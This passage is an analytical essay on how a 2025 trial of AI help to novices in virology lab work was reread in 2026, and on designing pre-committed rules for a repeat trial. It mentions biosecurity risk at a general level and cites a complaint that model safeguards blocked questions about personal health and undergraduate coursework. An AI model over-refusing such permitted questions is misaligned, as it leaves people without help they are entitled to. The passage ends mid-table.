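After learning the 2025 result, most respondents lowered their forecasts for later trials, but they still expected people with AI to improve. Their median forecast for the AI group is 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. If the internet group stays at 6.6%, the AI group would do almost no better than the internet group in 2026 and about 1.7 times as well in 2030.

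These are cautious estimates, and the first panel's mistake about the VCT suggests they could be too low. Parry and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected in the near term. Forecasters predicted that models would be able to answer benchmark questions years later than they actually could, but they also overestimated what novices could do with the answers.

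The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 runs only from 6% to 7.5%. In an AI group of 77 people, as in the original trial, only exactly five successes would fall within that range, but four or six would be little evidence against the forecasts. If the true success rate is 7%, ten or more people would succeed only about 4% of the time, so a result that high would be good evidence that the forecasters had underestimated AI again.

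A fivefold uplift would mean about 19 successes among the 77 people with AI and about four among the 76 without it. The median respondent put the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 at 0.7% given such a result.

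## How the trial was reread in 2026

The main result in Active Site's paper, dated 18 February 2026, was that four of 77 participants finished with AI and five of 76 finished without it. People on both sides soon explained why this did or didn't change anything. Nobody disputed the counts, but people disagreed about the assumptions used to interpret them, such as whether the models were good enough and whether novices were the right people to study. Some objections were years old and others were new, and the trial's records were detailed enough to test a few of them.

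### What a senior author made of it

Writing for METR, Luca Righetti called the result very informative and accepted it as a reason to lower estimates of the current risk. He had warned about the risk for years and had as much reason as anyone to explain the result away.

Righetti also cautioned that a trial's results depend on participants' skill at using the model as well as on its capabilities, so they may understate what the model would do for a more practised user. Outside developers, he said, may also need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. He thought trials might be "first among equals" among kinds of evidence, but he didn't want policymakers to rely on them alone.

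He wrote that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect, but he explained only how they might underestimate it. This trial could also have overestimated it, because Active Site gave people a fully equipped laboratory, and Hong and colleagues used models without the safety classifiers that a member of the public would face. If the result had been positive, skeptics would have rightly raised both points.

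Righetti also thought the result was evidence about threats other than novices. If so, a null result for novices should slightly lower estimates of how much AI helps trained scientists. He didn't draw that conclusion, and said researchers should start piloting trials with experts.

He advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good classifiers take months to develop and a company that waits for a positive result will be late. This advice does not depend on what the trial found, so someone can accept the null result in full and still agree with it.

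### A second study eight days later

On 26 February, Zhang and colleagues at SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, published a study of what novices can do on a computer. They gave 57 people with little biological experience problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, with or without AI.

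| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% |
| One task from a biological coding benchmark | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight benchmarks, and beat the experts on three of the four that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't consult colleagues, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage.

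Zhang and colleagues reported that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate. This seems to be a ratio of odds, not of success rates, because the interval they give for it, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. They put average accuracy at about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, which is about 3.5 times as high. That is still a large improvement, and much larger than any Active Site saw in the laboratory.

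*Novice Uplift?*, a critical essay on the study, objected that accuracy was still low even with AI, that nobody had done any laboratory work, and that the one task that really tested dangerous abilities gave the noisiest results. The first objection is weak. Specialists scored only 22% on the virology test, so a novice who scores 28% is doing well by comparison. The second objection is correct, and skeptics had raised it before either study. Zhang and colleagues themselves call the effect in physical laboratories an urgent open question.

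The third objection probably refers to Long-Form Virology, the only benchmark on which AI didn't help. Zhang and colleagues suggest that giving participants the key scientific paper left less for a model to add. They also disclose that they accidentally left out part of the instructions and that models sometimes refused to answer. These explanations are plausible, but they are also the researchers' reinterpretation of an unwelcome result. Running the task again with complete instructions and no paper would help test these explanations.

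Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI may be materially lowering the barrier of "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge", which goes further than their data. Their results support the claim about expertise. But much tacit knowledge is manual skill, which the study didn't test because participants worked only at a computer.

Writers could now choose between two studies. Hindustan Times presented both in May, while its November article on Britain's new biosecurity laboratory used Zhang and colleagues' study to introduce the uncertainty about novices. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, treats the studies as complementary and argues that AI is breaking down the mental obstacles to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. This was the most sensible interpretation available in March.

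Anyone who cites only one of the studies has to explain the choice. It would be inconsistent to dismiss a trial of 153 people as too small but accept a study of 57, unless the smaller study was better able to detect an effect. To some extent it was, because each of the ten people who did the written questions answered many of them and worked both with and without AI, which made differences in ability matter less. But ten people are too few to show much about novices in general.

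People also kept to their preferred way of stating uplift, as either an absolute or a relative gain. *Novice Uplift?* pointed to the low scores behind the multiplier, and a skeptic can similarly say that the laboratory trial ruled out a gain of 20 percentage points. Proponents quoted the multiplier, and can say that the trial did not rule out a doubling. Both habits are one-sided, but neither is a change of standard.

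### Old models and unpractised users

The most common reply to the null result was that the models were out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues mention people who took this view, and Active Site itself called the trial a snapshot of mid-2025. Gopal and colleagues had said in 2023 that future models would be the dangerous ones, so the argument was on record long before the result.

But Zhang and colleagues' participants used much the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. With models of the same generation, novices did about three and a half times as well on computer-based tasks but were no better at completing the laboratory work. The age of the models therefore can't explain why the two studies had such different results, though it could be a reason to expect a different result next time.

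Not everyone can dismiss the null result on the grounds that better models came out afterwards, because some people had made claims about models that already existed. In April 2025 Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote that public AI systems already risked turning amateurs into capable threat actors, and in June Brent and McKelvey argued that the models then available increased the risk. The trial began two weeks later with models at least as good, so its null result is direct, though not strong, evidence against those claims.

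A second reply was that participants used the models badly. Righetti pointed to the 40% who never uploaded an image, but added that more data were needed to know whether this mattered. The trial data give the objection little support. Hong and colleagues found an odds ratio of 0.95 (interval 0.59 to 1.52) between uploading images and succeeding at cell culture, where 1 would mean no relationship, so people who sent more photographs apparently did no better. The odds ratio for overall use was 1.39 (interval 0.71 to 2.73), so heavier users may have done somewhat better.

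Before they learned who was in which group, the researchers had also planned to check whether people with more experience of language models benefited more, and they found no clear sign that they did (P = 0.12). The plan shows that the researchers had thought of the problem in advance, which is some evidence that the objection is honest, though not that it is strong. All these checks were limited to cell culture because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks.

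Zhang and colleagues' study gives the objection better support. On the molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices using AI. On LAB-Bench, it scored 60.5% and they scored 42.2%. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which suggests that many would have done better to trust them.

That would have been poor advice in the trial's cloning task, where the models were often wrong. A novice usually can't tell in advance whether the models will be right about her problem. If "using AI well" means accepting its good answers and rejecting its bad ones, it requires much of the expertise that AI was supposed to replace.

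Critics of the trial also doubted that the participants resembled real attackers. Active Site paid them by the hour, whereas Righetti's 2024 design included a large reward for success. But it isn't obvious that stronger motivation would increase the difference AI makes, because a determined attacker might put more effort into learning to use the models but would also put more into searching the internet.

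The trial also barred participants from asking other people for help. They could read discussion forums but not post on them, and they couldn't use email. A real attacker could write to a scientist with a cover story. But human advice is a substitute for a chatbot's, so making the trial more realistic in this way would probably have helped the internet group more than the chatbot group and made the uplift smaller.

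### The null as proof of tacit knowledge

Skeptics also read too much into the result. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, some argued that it confirmed the importance of tacit knowledge. *From Protocol to Pipette* makes a moderate version of this argument, inferring from the trial that manual dexterity and familiarity with equipment are still significant barriers. It cites as evidence that both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, which it takes as a sign that people learn physical skills better from demonstration than from text.

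That may be true, but it doesn't show that the skills are a barrier. Both groups had access to YouTube, which is free. If videos teach novices to handle cells, a would-be attacker can learn the physical skills at home, with or without AI. The YouTube finding is a reason to expect low uplift from chatbots, but it is weak evidence that the risk of an attack is low.

The trial also can't be called proof of anything, because its wide uncertainty interval includes the possibility that AI more than doubled the number of finishers. The AI group was ahead on nearly all the intermediate steps, many of which involved physical work. If a chatbot couldn't help at all with physical skill, the AI group should not have got further.

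Olvera makes the fullest case of 2026 for the importance of tacit knowledge, though she does not cite the trial. She argues that almost everything in biology happens in liquid, and that moving liquid properly takes practice. Molecules break if handled roughly. Solutions have to be at the right concentration, which experienced workers can often judge by eye. A single stray bacterium can take over a culture within hours. A person working alone in a garage might take weeks to understand why everything kept failing.

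She explains clearly why laboratory work is difficult, but Active Site's figures suggest that she overstates the difficulty of the basic parts. About four-fifths of the novices passed the pipetting task, and more than half of those without AI managed cell culture, despite the risk of contamination. A reader with laboratory experience had similarly objected in the comments on her essay that most of this work needs only ordinary coordination and first-year chemistry. Her argument better fits the harder tasks, such as virus production, at which few people in either group succeeded.

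The null result alone can't show why people failed. The trial would have found little uplift if the models had given perfect advice but the novices had lacked the manual skill to follow it, or if the novices had been fully capable of the physical work but the models had told them to do the wrong thing. Both explanations predict the result about equally well, so someone had to look at what the participants had done to choose between them.

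### What the notebooks showed

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis of the cloning task, on which the AI group had done slightly worse than the internet group. Before starting the physical work, participants had to plan on a computer, picking the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and choosing a suitable method.

Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as asking for the correct materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, so it looked as if most of the others had failed during the lab work. But many had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues read the participants' laboratory notebooks to see which pieces they had used in their last attempt.

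| People with AI, cloning task | Number |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Asked for any materials | 60 |
| Used the correct pieces of DNA in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people had a workable plan, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. On the original count, the success rate would have been 12 out of 56, or 21%. Of the 65 people who failed, 17 never asked for materials, 17 had a workable plan, and 31, nearly half, had a plan that could not have worked, which is the kind of mistake a chatbot should be able to prevent.

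Rodriguez and colleagues also read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. This explains part of the failure, but not all 31 faulty plans, because some participants may have misread or ignored good advice.

The reanalysis's use of each person's last attempt also matters, because it can make physical skill look less important than it was. Someone might choose correctly at first, spoil the experiment twice, conclude that the plan must be wrong and switch to a worse one. The reanalysis would count her as a planning failure, although her original problem was carrying out the experiment. People who succeeded can't be misclassified this way, since their last plan must have been a good one. Rodriguez and colleagues appropriately acknowledge that the success rate at the bench "could be as high as" 41%.

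All these figures are for people with AI. They can be used to estimate what AI contributed only if the researchers also recoded the internet group's notebooks by the same rule. About 14 of the 76 people in that group, who had no AI, succeeded at cloning. If 29 of them had workable plans, then 48% of those succeeded, and AI made little difference to either the planning or the physical work. If 50 had workable plans, only 28% of those succeeded, and AI would have made people worse at planning but possibly better at the physical work, with the two effects roughly cancelling out. Hong and colleagues found that both groups asked for correct materials at similar rates, but the reanalysis shows that this measure is unreliable.

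Nobody seems to have predicted the objection about bad advice, but it was on record from the day of the result, because Hong and colleagues themselves reported the models' mistakes in cloning. If the AI group had done better, SecureBio and RAND would have had less reason to search the transcripts for mistakes, though a skeptic might have searched them for signs that the models had done the participants' thinking.

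The finding is also a problem for people who rely on benchmarks. Active Site had chosen its models partly for their scores on a benchmark of cloning problems and on the Virology Capabilities Test. The same generation of models then gave novices bad advice about a fairly ordinary cloning problem. SecureBio, which built the virology test, published the reanalysis. It shows that in 2025 a high score did not guarantee good advice, even on a task that required no hands-on work.

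The rereading also blurs the division between thinking and physical skill in *From Protocol to Pipette*. In the cloning task, the trial measured both, and participants' thinking often went wrong first. Because the trial took place in a laboratory, it had been natural to assume that it measured only physical skill.

Rodriguez and colleagues claim that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better, so future trials could find more uplift. A repeat of the trial can test this. As a rough estimate, if all 60 people who asked for materials had had a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded at cloning, that would have been about 25 people, or 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is generous, because the people who planned well were probably better at lab work too.

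Even so, the effect on the main measure would be small. Of the 12 people with AI who succeeded at cloning, four finished all the core tasks. If 25 succeeded at cloning and the same share finished, there would be about eight finishers, or 11% of the group, compared with five in the internet group. That would be another null result, and everyone could make the same arguments they made in 2026.

A repeat of the trial should therefore report how many people in each group had a workable plan. If that number is much higher with AI and more people also succeed at cloning, bad advice was the main obstacle. If people plan much better but still fail at the lab work, the skeptics who stress physical skill will have strong evidence for the first time. If newer models don't improve people's plans, Rodriguez and colleagues were wrong about what those models can do for a novice.

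### From novices to trained scientists

Some proponents instead concluded that novices had been the wrong people to study. A trained scientist knows what to ask and can spot a bad answer, so she should benefit from a better model sooner than a novice does. By the time a trial found that novices could complete the work with AI, they argued, AI would have been helping scientists for years, and the warning would come too late.

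Coming after a null result, this looks like a clear case of goalpost shifting, because much of the public alarm, including Amodei's, had been about novices, and the companies' thresholds were mostly about people with basic training.

But the concern about AI helping scientists is older than the trial. OpenAI's first framework in 2023 covered help for experts, and half the participants in its January 2024 study had doctorates. The clearest example comes from Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described a mid-2024 paper in which he and his colleagues compared five kinds of attacker, from novices to highly capable groups, over the two years to mid-2026. They expected AI to help those in the middle most. They thought the strongest groups could already do terrible things without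 it, and were "pretty sceptical" that novices could do much even with it.

Moulange apparently recorded the interview early in 2026, since he mentions a cold he had over Christmas. When he said that studies had found little uplift for novices, he cited RAND and the AI companies, not Active Site's trial, so he wasn't trying to explain away its result. Because he had expected a null result for novices, the trial gives him little reason to change his views.

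His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, made the argument more precise by suggesting that people's chance of success rises with expertise along an S-shaped curve. People at the bottom fail whatever help they get, people at the top succeed anyway, and those in the middle gain most. A simple numerical version assumes that AI doubles everyone's odds of success.

| Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Gain in percentage points | Ratio |
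|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 6.6% | 12.4% | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 1.3 |
| 95% | 97.4% | 2.4 | 1.03 |

Although AI gives everyone the same help, semi-experts gain most in percentage points and novices gain most as a ratio. "AI helps semi-experts most" and "AI helps novices most" can therefore both be true of the same facts. People who argue about which group to study should say which measure they mean.

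The number of people in each group matters too. Suppose that one person in a million would commit mass murder with a pathogen if they could. There would be 300 such people among 300 million Americans and 0.2 among 200,000 biologists with doctorates. If AI adds 0.2 percentage points to each novice's chance of success and 5 points to each scientist's, novices account for 60 times as many extra successes as scientists. For scientists to be the greater worry, AI's help to novices must be close to zero, or scientists must be much more likely than other people to want to do this.

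Past attackers give some support to the second possibility. Moulange mentions Bruce Ivins, a leading anthrax specialist at an American defence laboratory, who allegedly sent the 2001 anthrax letters. Aum Shinrikyo had doctors, engineers and microbiologists, and Olvera puts its wealth at about a billion dollars, but its biological attacks failed completely. The cult shows that trained people sometimes want to use such weapons, but also that training and money may not be enough to succeed.

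Moulange's evidence that AI already helps scientists comes from Anthropic's tests, in which people with doctorates did much better on written tasks with Claude Opus 4.5. He admits that the groups were small. A larger problem is that the tests didn't measure laboratory work, and the trial had just shown that, for novices, large gains on written tasks need not lead to gains in the laboratory. The gains might carry over better for scientists, who already have bench skills and would probably have noticed the bad cloning advice, but scientists with that much knowledge may not need advice on cloning. Nobody has run a large laboratory trial with scientists, so the claim that AI helps them more than novices is a reasonable prediction with little direct evidence.

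Righetti wants such trials but expects them to be much harder to run. One difficulty is that experts differ enormously. A solution is to have each scientist do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, so that she serves as her own control. If the argument about scientists is right, these trials should find clear gains with current models. A proponent who relies on it ought to accept in advance that a null result would count heavily against it, because the only better-qualified group left would be states.

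Whether someone moved the goalpost depends on what they said before. Moulange did not move it. An advocate who warned mainly about novices until February 2026 and mainly about scientists from March has changed her claim. She can't cite Moulange's record to show that she was consistent, and she should at least lower her estimate of the danger from novices when she brings up scientists.

Moulange is less convincing when he gives a probability. He put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1% to 2%, and said the Forecasting Research Institute's experts had arrived at about the same number. But their 1.5% was the chance of any large human-caused epidemic in 2028 if AI met a certain condition. AI had met it by the time of the institute's next survey, and the median estimate in that survey was 0.3%. His estimate may still be right, but the experts' forecasts don't support it.

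### Attempted misuse, materials and motive

Anthropic's September report on five cases of possible misuse is good evidence that trained people use chatbots for work on dangerous biology, but not that they do so more often than novices. All five cases involved working scientists, as Moulange's argument would lead one to expect, so the report seemed to support those who worry about trained users. But Anthropic chose its most notable cases, and a scientist asking about dangerous biology is more notable than a novice asking a vague question.

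Drew Endy was still fairly unworried about chatbots that month, but he at least said that the arrival of models built specially for biological research would change his mind. Other skeptics emphasised obstacles outside the laboratory. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, had told Hindustan Times in May that releasing a deadly agent takes far more than putting genetic material into cells. Steph Batalis stressed that few people with the skills have the motive.

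Skeptics as a group had been pointing to obstacles other than information since 2023. Those objections would apply equally to a positive trial, so they easily pass the second question. But if attacks are rare for lack of motive, it hardly matters whether AI helps novices with cloning, and the null result should not have reassured anyone much. A skeptic who treated the trial as decisive in February and motive as decisive in September was relying on two different arguments, and should say which one would still hold if the next trial were positive.

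Testing the objections about materials and motive requires different evidence. On materials, Moulange cites work at Microsoft in which the screening used by DNA suppliers failed to catch some AI-altered versions of a known toxin. The researchers never made the toxin, so the work shows only a weakness in one safeguard. On motive, he cites Jeff Alstott, formerly of RAND, who told a Senate committee that classified records contain evidence of people wanting to use biological weapons strategically. If that is right, Batalis's argument is weaker than it looks from outside government. But outsiders can't examine the evidence, and Alstott's statement doesn't show that such people are common or that a chatbot would help them.

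Some skeptics objected most to how much the precautions blocked. *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist in June, accused the company of making strong claims about biological risk with little public evidence that its models were competent at biology. The biologist complained that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 were so broad that they blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. Righetti shares part of this concern and expects wrongful refusals to matter more as AI becomes more useful to scientists.

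The biologist's claim about competence contradicts Rodriguez and colleagues' claim that 2026 models give correct advice where 2025 models failed. If the biologist is right, people with AI should again plan badly in a repeat of the trial. SecureBio has more at stake in a repeat. In late October, Jia and colleagues argued on its site that beginners can learn basic laboratory skills in weeks. Nine days later, Rodriguez and colleagues argued there that bad advice had held novices back and that newer models don't give it. If both arguments are right, novices with a 2026 model should do clearly better at cloning than novices without one. If they don't, SecureBio will no longer be able to explain the result by bad advice or by the difficulty of the skills.

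## How to write a commitment that would bind both sides

The results of a repeat of the novice trial could count against several claims, including SecureBio's. But unless people say beforehand how they would interpret each possible result, they can reinterpret the new trial as freely as they did the old one. Researchers, forecasters and companies already use four methods to limit this, but each still leaves some room for reinterpretation.

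| Device | What people fix in advance | What they can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-registration | The measure and the analysis | What the result means for the risk |
| Conditional forecast | What they would believe | What they would do about it |
| If-then rule | What they would do | The rule itself |
| Adversarial collaboration | A test that both sides accept | Whether they accept the result |

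Hong and colleagues registered their trial, and nobody disputes that four people finished with AI and five without it. People still disagree about whether this result should reassure anyone, because no registration covers how to infer the chance of an attack from the results of novices in a well-equipped laboratory.

The Forecasting Research Institute's respondents estimated the risk of an outbreak under different results. But they didn't have to say at what risk a company should hold back a model, so two people could give the same forecast and still recommend opposite policies.

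AI companies' safety frameworks do specify actions, but the companies can rewrite them, as Anthropic did with its CB-2 threshold two weeks before it published a result.

### Triggers that lead to more assessment

Governments can adopt if-then rules too. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, recommends that the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute develop an "if-then" strategy. The agencies would track new datasets and AI models, and each development on a list would prompt them to look for a particular danger. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a commentary from the University of Virginia, praises this as a pragmatic alternative to blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks.

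The committee paid as much attention to data as to models, because developers need a large dataset before they can train a capable biological model. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from about 200,000 known structures. A new dataset can therefore be an early sign of an ability that no model has yet. For example, the committee said that if researchers establish clear links between viral sequences and virulence, the agencies should evaluate whether AI models can predict or design virulence. It also said that if a model could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate, the agencies should assess the risk of weapons development.

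All four of the committee's examples end with an instruction to evaluate, assess or watch. None specifies what an agency should do if the assessment turns out badly, so the strategy settles less in advance than the companies' frameworks do. The examples also rely on words such as "robust" and "predictably" rather than figures. It isn't clear whether either agency has assessed any of these triggers since, and the recommendation doesn't require them to publish their findings if they do.

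The strategy wouldn't settle the argument about novices. The National Academies committee studied tools trained on biological data and excluded general chatbots, along with the studies of them by Soice and colleagues, RAND and OpenAI. Its triggers are more relevant to people like Drew Endy, who worries mainly about specialised models. In 2025 the committee thought that no available tool could design a virus from scratch, and it knew of no dataset that could train a tool to do so. Endy could adopt one of the triggers, add a date, and say what he would recommend if a model met it.

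### Opponents who agreed on a test

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman recommended adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together, as an alternative to what he called "angry science".

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) made one of the most ambitious attempts in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, which tested two theories of how brain activity produces consciousness. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how strongly a network influences itself as a whole, and its supporters expect to find it mainly toward the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part.

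Supporters of both theories and a group of neutral researchers, together called the Cogitate Consortium, agreed on three predictions and on what would count as passing or failing each one. They also registered in advance how they would interpret the outcomes, and gave some predictions more weight than others. The neutral researchers then collected and analysed the data without the supporters' involvement. The 256 participants looked at pictures of faces, objects and letters while researchers recorded their brain activity by one of three methods. The team tuned its analysis on a third of the data and ran the final tests on the rest.

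Both theories failed an important test. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture did, as integrated information theory predicted, but the researchers did not find the sustained synchrony between visual areas that the theory also required. The workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. The first burst occurred, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded both bursts.

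Neither side was ready to concede when the team presented the results in June 2023, according to The New York Times (2023). Supporters of integrated information theory suggested that the synchrony was missing because too few electrodes were in the right place. There were only 12 in the early visual areas and 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Stanislas Dehaene, who developed the workspace theory, suggested that participants had stopped thinking about each picture before it vanished, so they never became conscious of its disappearance. A later defence of his theory, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, adds that the study used only clearly visible pictures and so couldn't compare conscious with unconscious processing, which is what the theory is mainly about.

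Some of these objections are better than others. Doctors had implanted the electrodes to treat epilepsy, so nobody could know exactly where they would be until patients had volunteered, and Ferrante and colleagues accept that the sparse coverage may matter. The objections on behalf of the workspace theory are harder to excuse, because its supporters had endorsed the design, including the clearly visible pictures. To his credit, Dehaene suggested a new test, in which the disappearance would be more interesting to participants. Supporters of both theories have also signed up for another round. Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, who defend integrated information theory, co-wrote *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which describes a test in monkeys and mice.

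The neutral researchers also had to depart from the plan. Too few electrodes met the registered criterion for one analysis, so they relaxed the criterion. After the registered measure of connectivity supported neither theory, they added another measure, which happened to favour the workspace theory in the electrode recordings. They labelled this result exploratory, but the theory's supporters could still cite it.

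At the end, nobody was responsible for declaring that a theory had lost. Ferrante and colleagues wrote that readers might expect a verdict and invited them to weigh the evidence themselves. That was honest, given the mixed results, but it left each side free to emphasise its successful predictions.

People who hadn't taken part were even less willing to accept the test. The New York Times (2025) reports that 124 experts signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience and complaining that the experiment didn't test the theory's fundamental claims. One of them, Hakwan Lau, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and doubted that the results had affected the theories. *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness*, an essay in Nautilus (2025) by a consciousness researcher, concedes that the predictions didn't test the core of either theory, but argues that this was necessary to make the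 two comparable.

The same problem would arise with biological weapons. Skeptics and proponents could probably agree on a test of laboratory work, but many skeptics think the real obstacles are materials and motive.

Kahneman, who advised the project, thought that such collaborations could be worthwhile even if the opponents never changed their minds, because onlookers might change theirs. That standard also seems right for the dispute over AI, because the people who most need a clear result are officials and company boards, few of whom have spent years defending a position.

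Taking part also seems to be less unpleasant than one might fear. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects, who reported mostly minor personal conflicts but more work at the start than in an ordinary collaboration. People who agree to work with an opponent are presumably easier to work with than those who refuse, so this may not hold for the angriest participants in a dispute. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* warns that one or two joint experiments won't resolve a decade-long debate. But *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes a joint project by believers in extrasensory perception and their critics, whose disagreement is at least as deep as any about chatbots.

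A smaller collaboration had two features that Cogitate lacked. *Students’ motives for restricting academic freedom* brought together proponents of an earlier finding, their critics, and an impartial referee. The proponents also registered that they would consider student support for restrictions a problem if it exceeded 20%. They admitted that this threshold was somewhat arbitrary, as any would be, but readers can at least hold them to it.

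Koch himself kept a much simpler commitment. In 1998 he bet the philosopher David Chalmers a crate of wine that science would locate the seat of consciousness within 25 years. Nautilus reports that he conceded on stage in 2023 and handed over a bottle. The bet specified the parties, a date and what the loser would owe. They could settle it by deciding whether the question was still open, without having to decide which theory was true.

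### Trials twice a year

A trial's result will become outdated, whatever two opponents sign about it. Writing for METR in 2026, Righetti proposed running trials about twice a year, and more often later. Companies would still test each new model with benchmarks, and the trials would periodically show whether the benchmark scores were a good guide to what people could do.

This would help a lot, but it wouldn't fully answer the complaint that null results are out of date. Active Site's paper came out almost six months after its participants finished. With a trial every six months and the same delay, the most recent published result would always describe models between about six months and a year old. Righetti also mentions a continuous trial, in which researchers would recruit new participants as new models came out. This might shorten the delay if they published results as they went.

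The proposal depends on companies being able to correct a mistake. If a trial shows that a model needs stronger safeguards, its developer can add them if it runs the model on its own servers. Righetti thinks a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable in that case. A developer that has published a model's weights can't take them back, so the trial would have to happen before release, which would mean a much longer wait than companies now accept.

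Money is a smaller obstacle. Righetti says most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model to a trial is straightforward. He suggests that AI companies could pool contributions or that government institutes could run the trials. He thinks the scarcest resource is people who can organise such a study.

Frequent trials would also make a false alarm more likely. If AI made no difference, each trial would have about a 2.5% chance of a significant result in AI's favour at the usual threshold. Over ten trials in five years, the chance of at least one such result would be about 22%. Proponents could then cite that trial and ignore the other nine. Anyone who commits to how they will interpret one trial should also say how they will combine it with the others.

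### The parts of a commitment

The table lists the parts a commitment needs, with an example of each for a repeat of the novice trial. The example terms are suggestions, and real opponents would surely bargain over several of them.

| Part | What it prevents | Term for a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Named signatories | Critics treating one person's words as a whole side's | One skeptic and one proponent, each signing only for themselves |
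| Actor | A switch from novices to scientists after the result | Adults with at most two weeks' experience of the main techniques, working alone |
| Task | The objection that the task was the wrong one | The three core tasks of the 2025 trial, with the same rules for success |
| Models | Disputes about which AI the result describes | The best models from three named companies on the first day, without safety classifiers |
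| How long the result counts | "A new model came out" | A null result counts for a year after publication, or until a model beats the tested ones by 10 points on a named benchmark. A positive result counts for all later models that score at least as well |
| Smallest effect that matters | A switch between ratios and percentage points | A rise of 6.6 points, which doubles the 2025 success rate without AI |
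| Reading of each result | Reinterpretation of an unwelcome result | A rule for positive, null and ambiguous results |
| Judge | Both sides declaring victory | A statistician who has worked with neither signatory |
| Dates | Convenient delay | Both statements public before the first session, and both responses within 30 days of the result |

The term on how long a result counts will probably cause the most argument. A null result, unlike a positive one, needs an expiry date, but a proponent shouldn't be able to dismiss it as soon as a new model appears. A benchmark is an imperfect way to decide when models have improved enough for the result to expire, since models with high scores in 2025 still gave bad advice on cloning. But the signatories can check a score, unlike an impression that the new model is much cleverer. They should choose a benchmark on which models still have room to improve.

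### How many people the trial needs

The smallest effect that matters determines how large the trial must be. Let *p* be the success rate with the internet and *q* the rate with AI. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided 5% test, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*q* − *p*)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. In the 2025 trial, 6.6% of the internet group finished. The formula gives about 318 for a doubling, where *q* is 13.2%, and about 81 for a rise of 15 percentage points, Righetti's example of a larger uplift, where *q* is 21.6%. A slightly more accurate version of the formula gives 321 and 84, so 320 and 85 are reasonable round figures. A stricter test, designed for small numbers of successes, would need roughly 350 and 100.

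The signatories should also choose the statistical test in advance, because a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit from AI, can detect a doubling with only about 250 people per group.

A skeptic who thinks that only a 15-point rise would matter can therefore accept a trial of 170 people in total. A proponent who cares about a doubling needs 640, because the smaller trial, with 85 people per group, would miss a real doubling about 70% of the time. If they can't agree on the smallest effect that matters, they should run the larger trial, which serves them both. Scaling the $1.9 million cost of the 2025 trial by the number of participants gives about $8 million, but this is probably too high because most of the costs are fixed.

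Running trials regularly could reduce the number of participants each one needs. If researchers already knew the exact success rate without AI, they would need only about 140 people with AI to detect a doubling of that rate. They could get closer to that number by pooling the groups that had the internet but no AI across trials, since new chatbots don't help people who can't use them. They would still need some people without AI in every trial, in case the new recruits were more able than the last group.

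### The rule for reading the result

Suppose each group has 320 people. The judge declares the result positive if the AI group does significantly better on the two-sided test, null if the 95% confidence interval rules out a rise of 6.6 percentage points, and ambiguous otherwise. If 21 people in the internet group finish, matching the 2025 rate, the result is null with up to 28 finishers in the AI group, ambiguous with 29 to 35, and positive with 36 or more.

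If a positive result required the AI group to do at least twice as well, a true doubling would fail to qualify about half the time by chance. This is a reason to set the threshold at 36 finishers, though a skeptic might object that 36 is well short of double.

The table gives the approximate chance of each reading, assuming that 6.6% of people succeed without AI.

| True effect of AI | Positive | Ambiguous | Null |
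|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 6% | 91% |
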